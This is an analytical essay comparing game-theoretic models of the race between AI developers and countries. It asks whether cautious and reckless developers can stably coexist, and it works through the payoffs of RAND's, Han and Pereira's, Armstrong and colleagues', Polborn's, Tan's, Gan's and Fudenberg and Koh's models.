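The report's appendix covers chicken, another name for the hawk-dove game. It gives two ways the race could become chicken, both with x above 0.5, so that the cautious country is more likely to win. Either coming second must be better than coming first, or c must be negative. Abraham and colleagues dismiss both as unrealistic, but the first doesn't lead to chicken anyway. If x is above 0.5 and B is above A, g is the product of two negative numbers and therefore positive, which leaves S below P as before. (Accelerating makes a country more likely to come second, which is now the better place.) Chicken requires c to be below g and g to be below zero, so acceleration would have to benefit everyone.

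### When two racers do more harm than one

A fixed c means that one country racing alone endangers the world as much as two racing each other. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and say that relaxing it would change the game. They don't work out how, but the calculation is short. Let both countries pay c1 if one of them accelerates and c2 if both do. Then

T − R = g − c1

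and

S − P = (c2 − c1) − g.

A stable mix therefore needs g to lie between c1 and c2 − c1, and the formula for the reckless share gives

(g − c1)/(c2 − 2c1).

If A, B and x stay at 100, 20 and 0.25, and c1 = 5 and c2 = 45, the gain g is 20, which lies between 5 and 40. The payoffs are R = 60, S = 35, T = 75 and P = 15, and the reckless share is 15/35, or 43%. The average payoff is then about 49, compared with 60 if everyone were cautious. If c2 were 65, the reckless share would fall to 27%. If c2 were 25 or less, everyone would be reckless.

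Such a range exists only if c2 − c1 is larger than c1, meaning that the second reckless developer adds more harm than the first. The gain from recklessness, g, is the same against either kind of rival, so the harm a developer adds by being reckless must be too small to deter it when its rival is cautious but large enough to deter it when its rival is reckless.

| Harm added by the second reckless developer | Small g | g in between | Large g |
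|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the first added | All cautious | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The same | All cautious | No such range | Prisoner's dilemma |
| More than the first added | All cautious | Hawk-dove game | Prisoner's dilemma |

The original RAND model belongs in the top row. Its second racer adds no harm, so even the smallest g rules out the "all cautious" column.

Shared harm can also be expressed in the terms of the basic game. The prize plus the cost of defeat, V + L, corresponds to 2g. The harm that one reckless developer does by itself, c1, acts like the private cost k. The cost of a clash, C, corresponds to 2(c2 − 2c1), so shared harm adds to C only to the extent that two reckless developers do more than twice the damage of one. In the example, V + L is 40, k is 5 and C is 70, so the earlier formula, (V + L − 2k)/C, again gives 43%.

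### Why independent accidents fail the test

Suppose each reckless developer has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm to each person. One reckless developer brings an expected harm of 10. Two bring 19 rather than 20, because there is a 1% chance that both would have caused the catastrophe and it can happen only once, so the second developer adds 9 where the first added 10.

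The same happens at any probability. If each developer's chance of causing the catastrophe is q and the loss is K, the first racer adds qK to the expected loss and the second adds only q(1 − q)K. If each racer could cause a separate accident with its own damage, the two would add equal amounts, which still rules out a mix. Assuming that only the winner's system can do damage doesn't produce a mix either. In the RAND model, c1 would then be (1 − x)c and c2 would be c, so the second racer would add xc. Since x is below one half, this is again less than the first adds.

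To pass the test, a reckless developer has to become more dangerous when it faces another reckless one. This could happen if two racing companies each skip tests they would have run against a careful rival. In the example where g = 20 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a developer with a 5% chance of causing one against a careful rival would need a chance above 13% against a reckless one. For the 43% mix, the chance would have to be about 26%, about five times as high as the 5%. Whether racing increases the danger that much is an empirical question. Brundage observes that outside testers get less time than they used to, but that doesn't answer it.

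Conflict is another candidate, because a war over AI may be far more likely when both countries are racing. RAND's model uses a single parameter, c, for both conflict and accidents, although the harm from each grows differently with the number of racers.

If one reckless developer already brings more than a 50% chance of total loss, a second cannot add as much again, because the total cannot exceed 100%. So a mix of cautious and reckless developers is possible only while a lone reckless developer is more likely than not to avoid disaster. If anyone who builds superintelligent AI by current methods will almost certainly lose control of it, as some people think, then the race is not a hawk-dove game.

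### Money made and lost before AGI arrives

RAND's report also has a longer version of the race, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, the countries earn returns that depend on both countries' choices. In this version, Abraham and colleagues find that mutual caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings high returns in the meantime.

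Interim returns can also produce a stable mix, even with a fixed c. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, e the interim return of a cautious country facing an accelerating one, and d the return of each country when both accelerate. For countries that keep to one strategy throughout, caution is the better reply to acceleration if

(1 − h)(e − d) > hg.

This can hold when two accelerating countries both lose money, as in a price war. Take g = 20 and c = 5, and suppose two cautious countries each earn 4 a round, an accelerating country earns 5 while its cautious rival earns 2, and two accelerating countries each lose 3. At h = 10%, 49% of players are reckless in the stable mix. At 15% the share is 71%, and from 20% up everyone is reckless. These earnings stay the same throughout, but they matter less as AGI gets closer.

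According to Abraham and colleagues, a country in any of their games will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. In the longer game, this is true only for some values of the interim returns, which they do not specify. Caution is worthwhile here because a developer that yields can avoid an ordinary commercial loss. In an industry where AGI still seems some way off, such a loss may be a more plausible source of coexistence than shared catastrophe.

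In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), another RAND author, also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. The paper begins with a single contest between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry less stable. Root finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Those risks would have to make recklessness unattractive against a cautious rival. Sustaining a mix of caution and recklessness would instead require a risk that grows faster once both sides are racing.

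### The doom threshold

The choice in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the LessWrong post of August 2026, is starker than RAND's. Each side either builds superintelligent AI or doesn't. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds and keeps control, it gains V by taking that amount from the other, which loses V. With probability q the winning side loses control of its AI, and both sides suffer a much larger loss, D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Written out, the payoffs are:

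R = 0

S = −(1 − q)V − qD

T = (1 − q)V − qD

P = −qD

Recklessness pays against a cautious rival only if T is positive, which means that q must be below

V/(V + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, each side would keep to an agreement not to build as long as it was sure that the other would too, so the difficulty would be verifying that the other side was complying.

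The post disputes Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Under the post's payoffs, the threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

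This argument depends on the ratio of D to V, and one commenter on the post doubted that it is always large. For an individual leader, winning the race might mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way could value victory nearly as much as survival, which would push the threshold back towards 50%.

No stable mix exists on either side of the threshold, because S − P is −(1 − q)V, which is negative at every q below 1. The algebra is the same as RAND's, with x = 0, g = (1 − q)V and c = qD. Only the winner's AI can cause doom, so the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do.

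In the comments, the post's author found that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, the game becomes a harmony game, in which caution is always best, at higher values of q. The test for shared harm gives the same result. If the two AIs go wrong independently and either failure is fatal, the second builder adds q(1 − q)D, which is less than the first added. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for q up to 10%, a coordination game from there to about 11%, and a harmony game above that.

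The post also reports that the threshold does not depend on L, the cost of losing to a rival. This result comes from treating caution as a complete halt, since nobody can lose a race that nobody runs. Cautious companies usually carry on competing. If they do, and a reckless company always beats a cautious one, two cautious rivals average (V − L)/2 and the threshold becomes

(V + L)/(2(V + D)).

With D = 9V, increasing L from V to 3V raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely among companies that keep building, but not among countries choosing whether to build at all.

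### Speed and setbacks in a population of developers

The analysis so far covers two players who each choose once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategies do well, which is closer to the biologists' model. Any two developers are equally likely to meet, unlike in races on networks.

Each race consists of many rounds. In every round the two developers share the income from their current AI products in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one saves that cost and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. Whoever finishes first takes a large final prize, and developers who finish together share it. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is r for a developer that is unsafe in every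 round and half of r for one that is unsafe in half of them. Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. (A conditional type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.)

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Counting the prize as 1 and averaging over rounds, the payoffs for the two unconditional types are:

R = 1/2

S = 0

T = s(1 − r)

P = s(1 − r)/2

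An unsafe developer finishes s times as fast, so it earns the prize at s times the rate. Han and colleagues derive two thresholds from these payoffs. If r is above 1 − 1/s, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe. If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), the population also tends to adopt safe behavior. For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. The paper calls the range between them a dilemma zone, because developers would earn more if all were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Below 33%, developers earn more when all are unsafe, although these payoffs leave out harm to the public.

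Safe and unsafe developers do not coexist in the dilemma zone, because S is zero and P is positive unless a setback is certain. T is above R as long as r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% when s = 1.5. So the lower part of the zone, from 33% to 67%, is a prisoner's dilemma, and the part above 67% is a coordination game.

In that coordination game, the tipping point passes 50% when r crosses the threshold 1 − 1/(3s). Reckless developers can take over the population if their share exceeds 18% at r = 70%, or 82% at r = 90%. At r = 78%, a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers could go either way. Evolutionary game theorists call the strategy favored from an even split "risk-dominant", but risk dominance does not determine whether a minority can survive.

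Larger races are worse for caution. Increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the threshold from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer that beats the rest.

### The 2026 numbers

A later version of this model accompanies a 2026 experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Races last nine rounds on average, and unsafe developers move at speed 1.5. Both developers play the same number of rounds, and whoever has advanced further at the end wins a prize of 100. The expected payoffs are:

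| | Against an always-unsafe rival | Against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always unsafe** | 68(1 − r) | 121.6(1 − r) |
| **Always safe** | 5.4 | 59 |

Two safe developers each earn 1 a round and half the prize, for a total of 9 + 50 = 59. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 a round and the whole prize, for a total of 121.6 before any setback. Its safe rival earns 0.6 a round and none of the prize.

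Safety becomes the better reply to a safe rival once r passes 0.515, and to an unsafe rival only once r passes 0.921. Below 0.515 everyone is unsafe, and above 0.921 everyone is safe. In between, an all-safe population and an all-unsafe population are both stable. A hawk-dove mix cannot occur because it would need r to be both below 0.515 and above 0.921.

Within the middle range, the tipping point is 32% unsafe at r = 0.6 and 97% at r = 0.9.

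The numbers are nowhere near a mix, and a quick calculation shows by how much. A setback multiplies both unsafe payoffs by 1 − r. Write T₀ and P₀ for those payoffs before setbacks. Then 1 − r has to be larger than R/T₀ and smaller than S/P₀, which is possible only if

R × P₀ < S × T₀.

Here the left side is 59 × 68 = 4,012 and the right side is 5.4 × 121.6, or about 657. To meet the condition, the safe loser's payoff, S, would have to be about six times as large. Alternatively, the risk could depend on the rival, with a risk below 51.5% against a safe developer and above 92.1% against an unsafe one. As in the RAND model, recklessness would have to be much more dangerous when both sides are reckless.

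### Getting caught can sustain a mix

The 2019 model also includes a chance that an unsafe developer is found out. The developer's products then earn nothing for that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. In a short race, this risk hardly matters compared with the final prize. In a very long race, where nearly all of the payoff is income earned along the way, it can produce a stable mix of safe and unsafe developers.

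Han and colleagues often use a market worth 4 a round, a safety cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5. With a 50% chance of detection each round, a 10% risk of a setback, and a race so long that the final prize is negligible, the average payoffs per round are R = 1, S = 1.8, T = 1.08 and P = 1.35. T is above R and S is above P, so both inequalities hold. The stable share of unsafe developers is 0.08/0.53, or 15%.

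A safe developer does well here by picking up the customers of a rival whose products have been withdrawn. Two unsafe developers are sometimes both caught, and then neither earns anything. With the other numbers unchanged, the mix exists only if the chance of detection is between about 39% and 54%. Below that range all developers are unsafe, and above it all are safe.

The result still holds if an unsafe developer's disaster wipes out its safe rival's earnings too, a version Han and colleagues also consider. In this example, that change reduces S to 1.62 and raises the unsafe share to 23%.

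This published AI race model has a stable mix, although the paper does not report one. Its payoffs differ from those of the hawk-dove game, however. The lowest is R, because two safe developers both pay for safety and gain no advantage from it, whereas in hawk-dove the lowest payoff goes to two hawks that fight. The mix also depends on a cautious company being able to serve the whole market immediately when its rival is caught, which is a generous assumption in an industry short of computing power.

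The mix of cautious and reckless developers disappears when the model leaves out detection. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version of this kind. Multiplying out its payoffs shows that R × P₀ is larger than S × T₀ whenever S is positive, whatever the speed, safety cost and prize. If S is zero or negative, a cautious developer facing a reckless one still cannot do better than it would by being reckless too, because P is never below zero.

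### Mixtures that come from mutation

The 2019 and 2020 papers could not easily have found a stable mix, because both assume that new strategies appear so rarely that one type has always taken over before the next arrives. In a finite population without new arrivals, chance eventually removes all types but one, though this can take extremely long if the mix is stable. The analysis then calculates how often the population moves from one uniform state to another.

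A frequency of 40% unsafe in these results therefore means that nearly the whole population is unsafe 40% of the time and nearly all of it is safe the rest of the time. For an industry, that would mean long periods in which almost no company was cautious, rather than six companies in ten being careful every year.

Cautious and reckless developers can coexist if new strategies appear more often. The model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits its human data best with a mutation rate of 5% and very weak selection, meaning that developers only slightly prefer to copy more successful ones. Under these conditions, strategies that strong selection would eliminate remain in the population. As the mutation rate rises, the model's four strategies approach equal shares regardless of their payoffs.

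Lowering the mutation rate, the rate at which developers switch strategy at random, is one way to tell a mixture sustained by mutation from a hawk-dove mix. Suppose recklessness always earns one unit more than caution, and the mutation rate is 5% per unit of time. The replicator equation with mutation added then leaves just under 5% of developers cautious. If the mutation rate drops to 0.5%, the cautious share also falls to about 0.5%. In a hawk-dove game, the cautious share would instead settle at the level set by the payoffs.

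In the AI industry, a mutation might be a founder starting a careful company on principle, or a board adopting a safety policy it doesn't expect to be profitable. A steady supply of such mutations would keep some companies cautious even if the race were a prisoner's dilemma. But each careful company would earn less than its reckless rivals, and the cautious share would shrink as soon as the supply slowed.

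## Testing models of development speed

A developer can be cautious to different degrees. It can delay a release by a week or a year, and it can give safety research 2% of its computing power or 20%. Several models therefore let developers choose a level of caution on a scale. Caution could then survive with every developer being moderately careful, or with some developers staying slow while others stay fast.

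Only the lasting difference in speed resembles a hawk-dove mix, and whether it can occur depends on how developers respond to each other. Suppose two identical developers settle at different speeds, so that the faster one has the slower rival. If developers go faster when their rivals do, the one with the slower rival should be the slower of the two, which is a contradiction. Identical developers that respond this way must therefore settle at the same speed. This also holds in larger groups, because any two members have all their other rivals in common.

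A difference in speed therefore lasts only if each developer responds strongly to its rival's changes, and in the opposite direction. If a developer slows by only half a unit for each unit its rival speeds up, any gap between them shrinks as they adjust. The gap grows only if the developer slows by more than one unit.

A small extension of RAND's two-choice race shows what such a split would look like. Let two countries choose speeds x and y between 0 and 1. As before, g is the gain from accelerating and c1 is the harm that one country does by racing alone. Now add an extra harm, m, that arises in full only when both go at top speed, so that the shared harm is c1(x + y) + mxy. The first country's benefit from a little more speed is then

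g − c1 − my.

The benefit of going faster falls as the rival's speed, y, rises. With g = 20, c1 = 5 and m = 35, a country does best at full speed if its rival is below 43% of full speed, and at zero if its rival is above that. Two identical countries end up with one at full speed and the other fully cautious, entirely because of the term mxy.

Developers that differ in skill or wealth can settle at different speeds even if the hawk-dove game doesn't describe their competition. In a hawk-dove mix, developers that are otherwise alike behave differently.

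### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of this kind, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

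A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" between teams, e, is the difference between winning and losing, like V + L in the hawk-dove table. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cost is an extra risk of ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Gain and cost balance when

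s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. A wide range of capabilities (a high μ) makes the race safer, because skimping on precautions then rarely changes who wins.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The paper does not work out what happens if one team departs from that level, but the answer follows from the same payoffs. If one team raises its safety to 0.6, the other's best reply is 0.56. If one cuts its safety to 0.4, the other's best reply is 0.47. Each team partly matches its rival's change, so the two return to a common level.

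Teams can choose different safety levels once they know their own capabilities. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability (for capabilities up to 2). A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker team takes more risk and still loses, with a score of 0.1 to the other team's 0.4. The difference in safety comes from capability, so two equally capable teams would choose the same level.

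When every team's capability is public, the top team can maintain a safety level of Δ/e without being overtaken, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, that level is 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below 0.2. Winning at 0.2 would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the lead shrinks to zero, so does the leader's safety.

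Information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% when teams know either their own capability or everyone's. In this model, the leading team is careful only when it has a comfortable lead, which it lacks when the teams are closely matched.

### The least careful developer sets the risk

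*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts from the fear of some Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, the outcome would have depended only on how large a bomb anyone set off, regardless of who won the war. The paper applies the same logic to AI.

Each of N developers chooses a level x, which measures how few restrictions it puts on its technology. A catastrophe happens if the highest level anyone chooses exceeds some unknown limit. Write F for its probability, which rises with that highest level. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability

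x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α sets how decisive strength is. If α is close to zero, everyone has about the same chance, and if it is very large, the strongest developer almost always wins. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs everyone 1. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

(1 − F) × (its chance of winning) × π − F.

A developer below the highest level can loosen its restrictions a little and improve its chance of winning without changing F, because someone else is still the least careful. (In RAND's model, too, a second reckless developer adds nothing to the danger.) Such a developer therefore always gains by loosening, so in every equilibrium without randomising, all developers choose the same level, even if some care much more about winning than others do.

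Several levels of recklessness may be stable when all developers share them. The developer that values the prize most determines which ones, since it has the strongest reason to be more reckless than the rest. Total recklessness is always stable, because a developer that showed restraint when everyone else had dropped all restrictions would lose the prize and protect nobody. The race is therefore a coordination game in which developers choose from a range of levels. Polborn notes that if developers moved one after another, the safest stable level would be the natural outcome.

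Polborn also discusses a version in which developers have to pay for speed. A developer that values winning considerably less than the leaders do, such as a small, less ambitious company, may then be careful and choose a lower speed. Developers with roughly the same stakes still have no reason to diverge, and they choose exactly the same speed.

### Harm that comes either way

The size of a catastrophe can drop out of a developer's decision altogether. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how, using a race in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it goes wrong, and D the loss each player then suffers. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

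Leader: (1 − q)V − qD − I

Follower: −qD

The follower suffers the disaster too. Subtracting one line from the other leaves (1 − q)V − I, with no D in it. A player would rather lead than follow as soon as V exceeds

I/(1 − q).

Leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q). With I = 5, q = 50% and D = 100, players rush to deploy once V passes 10, even though their expected payoff from leading is negative until V reaches 110. Tan calls the range between 10 and 110 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, players still deploy at 10, but the region extends to 1,010.

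Both players were trying to deploy first, so the one that did not deploy was late rather than cautious, even though the outcome may look like a hawk meeting a dove.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's can have a stronger incentive to deploy. Suppose it puts its own chance of disaster at 40% and its rival's at 50%. Leading then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, where D is the harm from a disaster. Tan calls this benefit a "saviour premium". With D = 100 the premium is 10, more than the whole cost of deployment, so the player wants to deploy however little the AGI is worth. Its eagerness increases with the harm it expects from a disaster. The model describes a company that joins the race because it considers itself the most careful.

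The result depends on assuming that the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would also wait, holding back prevents the disaster, or at least delays it until safety research has improved the odds. D then affects the choice again, as shared harm does in RAND's model. Tan answers that RAND's players choose before a race starts, whereas the players here are already in one. The two results are consistent, because RAND's shared harm also cancels out once the rival is racing, which is why neither model produces a hawk-dove mix.

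If the leader alone were liable for an unsafe deployment, the danger would again affect the comparison. This liability is the private cost k described earlier, which could stop both players from deploying early but could not by itself produce a mix of strategies.

### How many rivals are worst

For Polborn, a race between two developers can be more dangerous than a race between ten. If risk rises in proportion to x, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

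1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)).

Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe (π = 0.1), and α = 3. The risk is then 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If strength is far more decisive (α = 30), the risks rise to 42%, 32% and 21%. A single developer would take no avoidable risk because it would win whatever it did.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. The paper finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk that AGI, once it arrives, brings doom.

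A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm outside the market would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate". This reasoning produces the suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level.

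Polborn worked on both models, and their opposite answers come from different assumptions. A useful way to compare races is to ask what one developer's extra speed does to its own prospects as the field grows. In the 2025 model, going beyond the common level raises everyone's risk by the same amount however many rivals there are. The improvement in the developer's odds is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 1/4 with two developers to 4/25 with five. The danger stays the same and the reward shrinks, so developers hold back. (This requires π to be no greater than 1. If a developer values victory more than it fears catastrophe, three rivals can be worse than two.)

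In the race between teams that know nothing about capabilities, by contrast, adding teams lowers safety. The reward for cutting safety stays the same, but a team's own recklessness matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely as teams are added. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field seldom has a weak winner.

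Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar comparison. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two labs, each chooses 11%. With three, each chooses 50%, and with four, each chooses 95%, the maximum the model allows. This result assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share of it as more labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger at a given speed, each may slow down as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in Gan's calculations, because there are more labs that could cause an accident.

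The effect of adding more AI developers therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the most powerful system anyone runs, more developers may not matter much or may even help. If it comes from whichever system arrives first, or from every system separately, more developers probably make things worse.

### When one developer slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that when a firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down in response, and everyone can end up better off. By the argument at the start of this section, identical firms that respond this way cannot stay at different levels of caution. But the result is encouraging for a cautious developer, because its rivals slow down too instead of using its restraint to win the race.

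Gan finds that the response can go in either direction. The model centers on a hurdle, which is the cut in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff) that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. If a single rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, the ordinary loss from waiting. A lab that slows alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together, so without a contest its hurdle would be three times as high, or 0.75%. The contest for commercial leadership raises it to 8.3%.

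In Gan's model, three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. Removing only the contest between the labs would reduce the risk to 12%. These figures describe a scenario taken largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for real companies. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which partly builds the contest's importance into the results. The difference between racing and the common rule comes from both the contest and the labs' neglect of shared danger. The contest accounts for 65% of that difference when the starting risk is 75%, but 44% when the starting risk is 25%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which the contest and the neglect can be removed.

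Suppose now that one of three equal labs slows a little. The other two become more likely to win, with two effects. They have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But their chance of winning has also moved from a third towards a half, where a small lead changes the odds most, and that is a reason to speed up. The larger the prize is compared with what a lab is worth without it, the more the fear of catastrophe counts. Gan shows that labs match a small slowdown if

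prize / value without the prize > N(N − 2),

and do the opposite if the ratio is lower. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. Two labs therefore always match, while opposite responses become easier to produce as the field grows.

One of Gan's cases is the closest that any of these models comes to a hawk-dove response, but the response appears too weak to produce a lasting split between labs. In this case, the prize only equals what a lab is worth without it, and three labs each put 8.4% of their computing power into research. Gan does not report how strongly the labs respond to one another, but interpolating between the published figures suggests that if one lab cut its research by one percentage point, each rival would add about an eighth of a point. A lasting split would require each to add more than a full point. The labs' dangers add up in this model, with no term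 like mxy, so only the prize links one lab's choice to another's.

In the main scenario the ratio is exactly 3, so rivals ignore a very small slowdown, but they respond to a large one by slowing down too. If one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three labs made the first lab's cut. The labs differ this much only because Gan holds the first lab at its low level. That lab would gain by speeding up again.

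### A leader that can afford to wait

Developers in all these races except Tan's choose a level once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms see how far each has got and change their speed at any moment, to anything between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The model's safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady speed, z, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

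Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, b. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- Below (1 − z)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with each other at the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace for good.
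- From there up to (1 − z)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − z)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower boundary is the profit growth that each firm gives up if both slow to the threshold's speed. The upper boundary, (1 − z)a, is the profit growth that a firm gives up if it slows alone. It is higher because the rival's capability keeps growing. For a = 2, b = 1 and z = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

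Below the lower boundary, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they face no dilemma, regardless of what the public prefers. The middle range is a coordination game. Two evenly matched firms using these two strategies do not settle into permanently different speeds in any of the ranges.

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races. The leader may race for a while, but if safety is not too far behind, it then pauses or slows to the threshold's speed until the other firm catches up. Once they are level, both firms follow the threshold, or wait for it if they are above it. The follower's racing does no harm while it is behind, because only the leader's capability determines the risk. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects the other firm to pace afterwards.

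Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader advances at half speed while the follower races, they draw level after 0.2 units of time and then stay at the threshold together. Whether slowing down benefits the leader depends on what the follower will do later. If the follower will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the follower catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once.

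These two firms follow the same strategy of pausing when ahead and racing when behind. They would swap speeds if they swapped places, and the difference between them ends when they draw level. An observer who saw them on only one day might still take them for a dove and a hawk. In a hawk-dove mix, a cautious developer would stay cautious after its rival caught up, and being ahead would not by itself make a developer more careful. One would have to follow AI companies through a change in which one is ahead to tell a shared strategy from a hawk-dove mix.

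One equilibrium in the paper comes nearer to coexistence. The firms take turns at risky development, with one holding back now and the other later. Each firm is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, so neither is permanently cautious. Both can earn more this way than by pacing together if they can condition their behavior on the whole history of play, the hazard above the threshold is constant and in the middle range, and a exceeds the hazard plus the discount rate.

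Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies often have more capable models internally than the public can see, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks its restraint can race unnoticed for the length of the delay and keep the resulting lead. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and works at any delay if it is above the upper one. Between the boundaries, pacing works only up to a maximum delay. When the hazard is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile, this maximum is so short that firms need to see each other's progress almost immediately. With a = 2, b = 1, z = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

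### The models side by side

The table compares developers with the same abilities and stakes. Its last column gives the effect of going beyond two rivals.

| Model | What developers choose | Response to a rival | Can identical developers stay at different levels? | More rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level | Matching, in the two-team example | No; levels differ only with capability | Usually more dangerous |
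| Polborn | Restrictions on the technology | Matching: nobody stays more careful than the least careful | No, unless they randomise | Safer, if π is at most 1 |
| Tan | When to deploy | Matching: each tries to deploy first | No; the follower is only later | Shared harm still cancels out |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | Matching, after a credible commitment | No, as long as they match | More dangerous |
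| Gan | Share of computing power for research | Matching or opposite, depending on the prize | Unlikely; opposite responses look too weak | More dangerous in the calculated cases |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Depends on position and history | Only temporarily, while one leads or they take turns | Two firms only |

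## Checking whether a handful of known rivals can hold a mix

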